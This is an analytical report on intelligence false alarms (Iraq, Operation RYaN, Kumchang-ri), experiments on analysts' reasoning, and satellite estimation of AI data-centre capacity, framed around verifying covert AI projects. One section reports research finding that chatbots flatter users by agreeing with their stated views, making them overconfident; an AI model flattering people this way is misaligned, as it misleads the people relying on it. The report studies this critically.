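Iraq had made its innocence hard to prove. It destroyed its biological weapons in secret after the 1991 war while still hiding that it had ever made them, and only a few of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of these decisions. The Survey Group also concluded that he wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had such weapons. A government that ran a covert AI project and then quietly closed it could end up in the same position, with chips it could not account for and a record of lying about them.

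### Was the judgement reasonable?

In July 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee reported that groupthink had left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*. The committee's conclusions, reproduced by the website OnTheIssues, also describe "layering", in which analysts built one judgement on another without carrying the doubts forward. If a conclusion needs three steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, the conclusion is only 51 per cent likely. According to AP's *Senate report*, the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, called the assessments "unreasonable" as well as wrong.

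The WMD Commission was milder, calling the original hypothesis of hidden weapons "not unreasonable" given Iraq's record. But it thought the hypothesis had hardened over time into a presumption, and analysts then required proof that Iraq did not have weapons. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, also from July 2004, similarly found that overreaction to earlier underestimates had pushed assessments towards the worst case. Butler criticised the government's public September 2002 dossier for dropping warnings about how thin the intelligence was.

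Robert Jervis, a Columbia University political scientist who advised the CIA, defended more of the analysts' reasoning. He argued in a 2006 article, and later in *Why Intelligence Fails*, that these inquiries had assumed a wrong answer must come from bad methods. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had lied to inspectors, and seemed to be giving up enormous oil revenue by obstructing them. Hidden weapons explained this behaviour better than any alternative offered at the time. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

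Jervis is probably right about the general suspicion, since even the correct calculation above leaves the analyst at 74 per cent. His defence is weaker for the tubes, because anyone who looked could have found the important facts about Iraq's rocket. The level of confidence also matters more than his argument might suggest. Suppose inspectors then searched far more thoroughly, with a 90 per cent chance of finding any laboratories, and found nothing. An analyst who started at 74 per cent would drop to 22 per cent, while one who started at 95 per cent would still be at 66. Excessive confidence made it seem pointless to give the inspectors more time.

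The inquiries disagreed more about politics than about the analysts' mistakes. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments, but an Energy Department analyst told it that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift in the 2002 estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. Senator Jay Rockefeller, quoted in FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, accused the administration of repeatedly presenting unsubstantiated intelligence as fact. The commission's finding and Rockefeller's charge are compatible, since leaders can exaggerate an estimate that analysts got wrong without any pressure.

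### Operation RYaN

The Soviet Union ran a warning system whose design encouraged false alarms. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced RYaN, an operation to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The name was a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what is publicly known about the operation comes from East German files and from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence.

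The KGB sent its foreign stations lists of possible indicators of war, and by late 1984 it had catalogued 292. Officers in London had to count cars and lighted windows at government buildings, watch senior officials' movements, and look for unusual activity at slaughterhouses and blood banks. One instruction treated a rise in the price paid to blood donors as a possible sign of war, although British donors were not paid. Lights in a ministry can also be on because staff are working late or cleaners are in, so the KGB could learn little from counting windows without knowing how many were lit in an ordinary week.

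According to Gordievsky, many officers abroad did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming information because Moscow expected it, and Moscow's concern grew as the reports arrived. An officer who has to find worrying signs will find some whether or not there is a threat, so the likelihood ratio of the report is close to 1. Reports from several stations answering the same instruction would not be independent confirmation. An AI monitoring agency could create the same problem if it judged its staff by the number of suspicious sites they found.

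In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet forces responded by raising the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Historians disagree about how dangerous the situation became. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence and concluded instead that the United States might have inadvertently placed relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

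Nate Jones, who helped get the 1990 review declassified, takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles argued in a 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, that Eastern bloc records show no sign that the leadership expected an attack during the exercise, and that RYaN was still far from a working system in 1983. The alert is well documented, but militaries often raise readiness as a precaution during a rival's exercise. The strongest evidence of what the leaders believed would be in Russian archives that remain largely closed. Even if Miles is right, the incentives Gordievsky described could have produced a serious false alarm in a worse crisis.

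Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, may have helped keep the episode small. He noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If US forces had raised it, the KGB would have had a real military preparation to report.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or plutonium plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from its known nuclear centre at Yongbyon. Satellite images had shown large excavations there. Either facility would have broken a 1994 agreement under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The suspicion reached the press in August and threatened support for the agreement in the US Congress.

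North Korea denied the accusation and at first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to admit American inspectors. The United States also promised more food aid and help with growing potatoes, which it described as separate from the deal. The inspectors visited that May and found a large, unfinished network of mostly empty tunnels. The State Department reported that the site had no reactor or reprocessing plant and that its layout was unsuitable for a reactor. A second visit a year later found no important change, and outsiders never established what the tunnels were for.

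The visit resolved the question about Kumchang-ri but could not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea. At about the same time, the country was acquiring centrifuge technology from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. The United States accused it of a secret enrichment programme in 2002, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. North Korea had been hiding nuclear work, but American analysts had suspected the wrong site and the wrong technology.

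### Three inspections or seven

A treaty can arrange access in advance so that governments do not have to bargain over each suspicious site, but they still have to decide how much access is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the failed attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. It had originally wanted about twenty but lowered its demand as seismologists learned to rule out more earthquakes.

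Suppose there are 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections have a 6 per cent chance of catching the test, and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If five of the 50 are tests, the chances of catching at least one rise to 28 and 55 per cent. Inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious tremors first. Neither three nor seven inspections could guarantee catching a lone test, but either number might deter a long series of tests.

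Daley points out that no technical expert had produced either figure. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying the inspections would allow. There were also disputes over procedure and treaty language. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, and the two countries carried out more than a thousand of them over the following decades. Anyone who demands more inspections to prevent cheating should consider the risk of getting no agreement, since without one the other side can do openly what it might have done in secret.

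### When does access settle an ambiguous signal?

A visit is most informative when the suspected object would be hard to remove or overlook. Suppose analysts thought it was 50 per cent likely that the tunnels at Kumchang-ri contained a reactor, and that inspectors had only a 5 per cent chance of missing one. Finding the tunnels empty would lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. If inspectors instead visited one site to look for a mobile laboratory, and had a 95 per cent chance of missing it, finding nothing would lower the estimate only from 50 to 49 per cent.

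An undeclared AI data centre falls between these cases. Nine months passed between the press reports about Kumchang-ri and the visit, long enough to remove thousands of chips. A large power supply and cooling system would be harder to remove, and an empty hall with both would need explaining. Inspectors could dismiss the suspicion much more confidently if they found a battery factory instead. A visit to a declared data centre would settle less, because the dispute would often be about what the chips had computed.

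Governments also have to agree beforehand on what would count as reassurance. In early 2003, many American officials expected inspectors in Iraq either to find weapons or to be deceived, so no inspection result could have shown that Iraq was innocent. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare all large training runs and a joint body can request access when the records look wrong. He warns that access that reassures one side may reveal the other's valuable secrets. Restricting access protects those secrets but leaves doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better analytical tools might not solve this problem, because inspectors who can learn more about compliance from chip records can also learn more about everything else.

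### The Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report falsely stated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

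The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

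The account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

Formatting the chatbot's answer as an official report made it look more reliable without adding any evidence, much as the word "credible" had done for Curveball. If analysts run many manifests through a chatbot, most of the cargoes it flags will probably be innocent even if it is usually right, as with the screening of a thousand sites. An analyst who uses a chatbot to search shipping records for smuggled AI chips would face a milder form of the same problem, because chip smuggling is more common.

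Officials prevented the boarding by tracing the claim to its origin. This did not require access to the ship, and they could have done it before sending aircraft. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying their output. If every report had to identify any conclusion generated by AI, readers would at least know where to look first.

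### What false alarms cost

War is the most serious possible consequence of a false alarm. The invasion of Iraq and the conflict that followed killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The false estimate was the main public justification for the invasion, but not its only cause, since some American leaders wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons. A false alarm about a covert AI project could also lead a government to attack or sabotage a data centre.

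Arms races kill fewer people but are harder to stop, because a government may not discover its mistake until it has built the weapons. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and some forecasts predicted that it would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the false alarm was only one reason. Fear of a German atomic bomb had similarly driven the early Manhattan Project, although Germany had essentially decided not to build one. A government that wrongly believed a rival was secretly close to a dangerous AI system might cut its safety testing to keep up. The rival could see it speeding up and respond in the same way, and by then both governments would have real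 evidence of a race.

Public accusations can also expose intelligence sources. To persuade the Security Council in 2003, Powell showed satellite images and played recordings of intercepted Iraqi conversations, which gave Iraq some idea of what the United States could see and hear. The CIA had an officer review the speech for possible damage to its sources. Such a loss may be worth it when the accusation is true, but after a false alarm the accuser has revealed its methods for nothing, and other countries can use the knowledge to hide real projects. The accused also loses if it has to disclose military or commercial secrets to clear itself.

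False alarms can make governments ignore later warnings, as Whaley's data on repeated alerts suggested. In 2007, when Israel asked the United States to bomb the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, the CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor. It had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it could not find the other facilities such a programme would need. President Bush decided against a strike. Vice-President Dick Cheney, the only senior adviser who argued for one, later attributed the others' reluctance partly to the bad intelligence about Iraq.

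## Experiments on how analysts weigh evidence

Confirmation bias became a popular explanation for the intelligence failure over Iraq. A 2004 US law required agencies to use structured techniques, written procedures meant to stop analysts from settling too early on a favourite answer. One of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), grew out of Heuer's advice to list several explanations and compare them. Researchers have tested ACH on company employees, working analysts and members of the public, with mostly disappointing results.

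### Three explanations for one building

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has eight steps. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses, lists the evidence, and draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. In each cell, the analyst rates how well the item fits the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes items that fit every hypothesis about equally well and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items, reports the conclusion, and names future observations that could change it.

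Here is an invented example for an undeclared building.

| Evidence | Covert AI data centre | Ordinary data centre | Battery factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use hardly varies | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| No deliveries of raw materials | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nobody can identify the owner | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The method ranks the covert data centre first because none of the evidence counts against it. But suppose that there are 50 ordinary data centres for every covert one, and that outsiders cannot identify the owners of 90 per cent of covert sites and 15 per cent of ordinary ones. The lack of an identifiable owner then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a covert site, and the other two items fit both kinds of data centre equally well. Even with the factory ruled out, the odds of a covert site are therefore 6 to 50, a probability of about 11 per cent.

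Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has no step for base rates. It also ignores ratings that show evidence fits an explanation, so an explanation that fits four pieces of evidence perfectly and one badly can rank below an explanation that barely fits any.

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH) calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It recommends ACH especially for controversial issues, because the matrix leaves a record of how analysts reached their judgement. There was little proof at the time, as *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found only one earlier experiment on whether ACH worked, in which the method helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

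### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Cheikes and colleagues ran their own test, which Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published in a journal under the same title. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants had to explain a 1989 explosion on the American battleship *Iowa* and considered three hypotheses: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches, and after each batch they divided 100 points among the hypotheses. Twelve of the participants used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

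The researchers measured bias by checking whether people who favoured a hypothesis rated the next batch of evidence as more supportive of it. Among participants without analytic experience, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily have been chance. ACH therefore seemed to reduce bias only among participants without analytic experience, who are the least likely to be doing the job.

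Even that result is fragile, because it compares seven people with five. ACH users also rated the evidence as they read it, while the others rated all 60 items at the end, which makes it harder to tell what caused the difference.

The experiment was more informative about the form confirmation bias takes. Participants read an item as pointing the opposite way from the researchers' assessment in only 14 of 984 ratings, but they gave more weight to items that supported their favourite hypothesis. Two analysts might therefore agree that a missing owner points towards a covert AI project and still disagree about how much it matters, so checking only the direction of each judgement would not reveal the bias.

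Martha Whitesmith tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on an intelligence scenario in 2019. According to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), she found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) found no confirmation bias with or without ACH. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and the participants who were supposed to use ACH did not apply it properly.

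### Fifty British analysts and a captured tribesman

The most detailed test with working analysts is by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to receive ACH training either before or after the experiment. The analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average, had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent) and how common 12 attributes, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing, were in each tribe.

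By Bayes' rule, the man had a 46 per cent chance of belonging to the Conda, who made up 30 per cent of the population. His attributes fitted the Acanda about as well, but they made up only 5 per cent of the population, so his chance of belonging to them was 8 per cent. An analyst who ignored the base rates could not have confidently said which of the two tribes he belonged to.

| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
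|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each attribute was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Training in ACH made analysts pay more attention to which evidence was informative and less to base rates, but it did not make them more accurate. Both the trained and untrained groups did only slightly better than guessing, which would have been right one time in four. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, which weakens the argument that ACH leaves a reliable record of analysts' reasoning. Only five followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most counted evidence both for and against, as the untrained analysts did, and Dhami and colleagues think this was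 the better strategy because it used all the information.

The same analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but the sum averaged 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the ACH group. The average error was 21 percentage points in the untrained group and 26 in the ACH group, though this difference could be due to chance.

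### Repeated clues and vague evidence

In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that ACH did not help people handle overlapping evidence, such as a large hall and a cooling order when one battery factory would explain both. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH users tended to treat two clues that always occurred together as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Filling in a separate row for each clue may encourage this mistake, which analysts could avoid by grouping reports by origin before they draw the matrix.

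ACH also made participants' probabilities less coherent, meaning that they were less consistent with basic rules such as adding up to 100 per cent. Individually, participants who used ACH were not significantly more or less accurate than the control group. But when the researchers averaged several people's judgements, the averages were less accurate after the participants used ACH than before, and the gap grew as they averaged more people's judgements.

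Karvetski and colleagues also tested a method based on Bayes' rule, in which people judged the parts of the calculation separately. The method did not improve accuracy either.

Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH using words such as "likely" instead of exact percentages, which defenders of the method could say analysts rarely receive. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, based on evidence from informants with different reliability grades. ACH users made no more coherent judgements than the control group and gave weight to evidence that favoured neither hypothesis. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. The participants were not analysts, but the results agree with the British ones.

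### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Statistical corrections to people's answers worked much better than ACH. The simplest is to make the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Suppose an analyst gives the covert data centre 50 per cent, the ordinary data centre 60 and the battery factory 40, a total of 150. Subtracting a third of the excess from each gives about 33, 43 and 23 per cent. This kind of correction cut the British analysts' average error from 23 to 15 percentage points.

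Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points. Most of the benefit came from adding a second and a third person, so even a small office could use the method. Part of the improvement came from cancelling out extreme values, which also reduced the error when random numbers were averaged. But only averaging the analysts' answers helped to rank the tribes correctly, so the analysts evidently had some knowledge that was hard to see in any one person's answers.

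Averaging works only if people make different mistakes. Fifty analysts who had all relied on Curveball would have produced an average as wrong as their individual answers. An agency assessing a suspected AI project would get more from three analysts who had seen different evidence, or at least had not discussed it, than from a large team that had read the same summary.

Several reviewers are also better than one at judging the quality of a report. In *Better Together*, 15 people rated the reasoning in 64 analytical reports using criteria based on the official standards the United States adopted after the Iraq failure. Individual ratings were unreliable even though the raters were trained, and *Better Together* recommends using at least three raters.

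Some training helps too. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) briefly taught 43 analysts to organise information, partly by drawing trees that break a population into numbers of cases. The share of analysts who always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53 to 83 per cent. Mandel tested them immediately after the instruction, so the result does not show how long the improvement lasted. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years, also found that training in probability and working in teams that shared information predicted accuracy.

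### How accurate are real forecasts?

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts made in classified intelligence work rather than in a laboratory. A Canadian intelligence unit covering the Middle East made the forecasts between 2005 and 2011 and gave each a numerical probability. In 94 per cent of cases, the probability was above 50 per cent for an event that happened or below 50 per cent for one that did not. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

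The analysts were also underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than their numbers implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The gap was larger for the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because the analysts were being careful. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same combination of accuracy and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that used words instead of numbers.

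The 94 per cent figure would be less impressive if many of the questions were easy. In both examples that Mandel and Barnes quote, analysts predicted that things would stay roughly as they were. Two countries would not start a war, and an uneasy partnership would not become a strong alliance. Grabo's remark about daily reports of a normal situation applies to forecasts like these. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous, although the scores stayed good when they added these back with approximate values.

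Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias in a much larger group. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they said a statement had a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. He calculated that 96 per cent of them would have done better if they had been less certain about every answer. They were especially prone to false positives, which here means assigning too high a probability to false statements. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

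Both findings can be right, because Friedman measured quick, intuitive answers to survey questions, while the Canadian forecasts came from written reports by specialist forecasters. A suspicion about a covert AI project may begin as an official's intuition and then become a formal report, or it may reach a commander without much review, as the false report about the Chinese ship did in 2026. Friedman's results are the better guide to the first reaction.

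The difference also affects how forecasts should be corrected. Mandel and Barnes made the Canadian forecasts more accurate by moving them towards the extremes, so that 75 per cent became 90 and 10 per cent became zero. The same adjustment would make the forecasts of Friedman's officials less accurate. An agency needs a record of its forecasts' accuracy before it can choose a correction, but Mandel and Irwin report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organisations do not keep one. Even for the Canadian unit, lowering 10 per cent to zero would be a bad idea where a miss could be catastrophic, since 10 per cent was the threshold for acting in the earlier example.

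### Rare targets in satellite images

Analysts who look for covert data centres in satellite images will spend nearly all their time on images that do not contain one. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, reports an experiment on how rarity affects this kind of task. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

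An agency that tests its image analysts on a set in which half of the buildings are data centres would therefore overestimate the share of data centres they will find in their actual work. It would then be too confident that a region has no covert site when a search finds nothing. Suppose the probability of a covert site was 5 per cent before the search. If the agency believes its analysts miss 7 per cent of such sites, it will lower the probability to 0.4 per cent. If they actually miss 30 per cent, the probability should be 1.6 per cent, four times as high.

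Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. An agency could counter this by mixing images of known data centres into analysts' daily work and telling them afterwards which ones they missed, though this would probably increase false alarms. Using software to pick out suspicious buildings first would also help, but an analyst checking the flags would still see mostly innocent buildings, since fewer than one flag in twenty was correct in the earlier screening example.

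The problem may be smaller in satellite work than in the laboratory. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a simpler search when people could correct an answer they had just given, which suggests that some misses were hasty key presses. Satellite analysts can also return to an image, and a data centre stays in place for years.

### Chatbots that agree with the analyst

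Language models can read far more permits, images and company filings than a person can, and they can also improve human forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), 991 people answered forecasting questions with the help of a chatbot. People with a strong model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no predictions. A version that the researchers had instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates also helped, so an improvement in people's scores does not show that the assistant's advice is sound.

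A chatbot may agree with an analyst who already suspects a covert project, which could make the analyst overconfident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants judged the same argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) tested how such agreement affects users, with more than 3,000 participants. Participants preferred a chatbot that agreed with them, but short conversations with it about political topics made their views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect.

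None of these experiments involved intelligence analysts or secret programmes, and newer models may behave differently. An agency could easily test its own system by submitting the same file twice, once with a note that the analyst suspects a covert AI project and once with a note that the analyst suspects a battery factory. If the system's probabilities change, its answer partly reflects the analyst's opinion and should not count as a second opinion. Analysts who consult the same model are also not independent of one another, so averaging their judgements would remove less error than averaging independent ones.

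### When the evidence may be planted

In the British experiment, the captured man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts knew that all the information about him was accurate. They also received a complete list of hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH does not help with such a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This is a fair reply to people who assume the method must be better than nothing. But one of the main reasons to use ACH against a deceptive opponent is to help analysts think of explanations they would otherwise overlook, and the experiment could not test this because it gave them every explanation.

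ACH also gives a deceiver an obvious target. In the example of the undeclared building, suppose the developer forges a contract showing that a retailer stores its data there. The analyst rates the contract −2 for a covert AI data centre and +2 for an ordinary one. This single forgery puts the ordinary data centre, with a score of −1, ahead of the covert one, with −2. Analysts could catch this at the step where they check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items. Training did make a difference here, as 15 of the 25 analysts trained in ACH checked how their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one of the 25 untrained analysts. An agency could keep that step and drop the scoring.

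Deception also makes it harder to say what counts as bias. Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which US Army analysts predicted where an enemy would attack. The analysts tended to grow more confident in their first choice, whatever it was, and sometimes dismissed contrary reports as deliberate deception. This was an error in the experiment because the researchers had written the reports to support two routes equally. A real enemy might have planted some of the reports, and the analysts might then have been right to dismiss them.

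Experimenters can score every answer because they know the truth. An agency can score a forecast about a war or an election within months, but it may never find out whether it was right to conclude that a country has no covert AI project.

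## What satellites, heat and power use reveal about data centres

Judgements about data centres are easier to check when nobody is hiding the sites, because owners, utilities and regulators often publish figures later. The research group Epoch AI maps such sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its results show how much outsiders can measure when the owner is not trying to stop them.

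### Estimating capacity from cooling fans

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, either around the building or on its roof; rows of backup generators along its sides; and a nearby substation. American substations are usually open grey slabs covered with boxes and cables, while Chinese ones are often inside a building. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity and sometimes includes blueprints of the site.

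Cooling equipment is the most useful of these features for measuring a site, because almost all the electricity turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type and the number and size of its fans. Analysts count the units and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

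IT power is the electricity available to the computers alone. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used the model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building there at only 79 megawatts, so installed cooling can apparently far exceed what the computers use.

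Judging by the product specifications, the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. The model is probably less accurate than that range suggests, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same comparisons. Confusing one type of cooling with another causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

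To estimate compute, analysts divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. The estimate depends heavily on this guess. Google's first Omaha building, which opened in 2024, has 79 megawatts of IT power and about 40,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the fifth, due in 2028, to have the same power but about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The two could look similar from above, so images are a better guide to a site's power than to its compute.

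### Stargate Abilene, building by building

OpenAI's largest data centre is in Abilene, Texas, and has eight main buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the evidence for each stage of construction.

| Estimated date | Main evidence | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Image of land clearing | None |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, with cars neatly parked, and the developer calls the first phase "live" four days later | 103 MW |
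| 24 December 2025 | Completion date in a state filing, and Building 2 looks finished by mid-January | 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look finished in March, but Oracle reports only 200 MW running in April | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle, which owns the chips, tells investors it has delivered six buildings | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | In March, Building 8 resembled Building 3 about seven months before it opened | 824 MW |

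The images date construction well but are much less reliable for dating when the computers started. In March 2026, Epoch AI doubted that Buildings 3 and 4 were fully running, partly because few cars were parked beside them. The November date is based on an analogy. Epoch AI has since changed Building 3's opening date in its timeline from April to May, which would push the last two buildings to late November.

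Epoch AI also compared six estimates of the total power each Abilene building needs, including cooling. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. This is precise enough to show that Abilene is one of the world's largest AI sites. However, some of the estimates came from direct reports of the site's capacity, and several opening dates came from company statements. A covert developer would withhold or falsify this information.

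### What images of Ajman and Memphis left open

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of two sites. In October 2024, the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image from the day before confirmed that work had begun. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The visible steel frame was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase alone.

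The earliest image, from May 2024, is the most relevant to covert projects. It was taken five months before Khazna announced anything, and it shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. An analyst who saw only that image would have had no reason to expect a data centre.

The second site was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. The study found three substations there. The local utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two of them, and the third was about as big as the larger one, which suggested that its capacity was also 150. The utility's later plans confirmed this, although the second substation was supplying 142. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

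The images could not show the chips, the speed of the cooling fans, or whether a substation served the data centre or a neighbour. Images taken during construction sometimes show how a hall's racks will be laid out, but once the roof is on, little visible from above changes except the parked cars. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers ordinary satellite images better for following construction than for monitoring operations, and poorly suited to finding unknown data centres.

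Epoch AI also usually starts with a lead. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched Madison County, found freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Without the report, they would have had no particular reason to search there.

### How much of the world's AI compute is on the map

Epoch AI's map now covers much more than the 15 per cent mentioned earlier. It launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now includes 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46 per cent of the AI compute in use worldwide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

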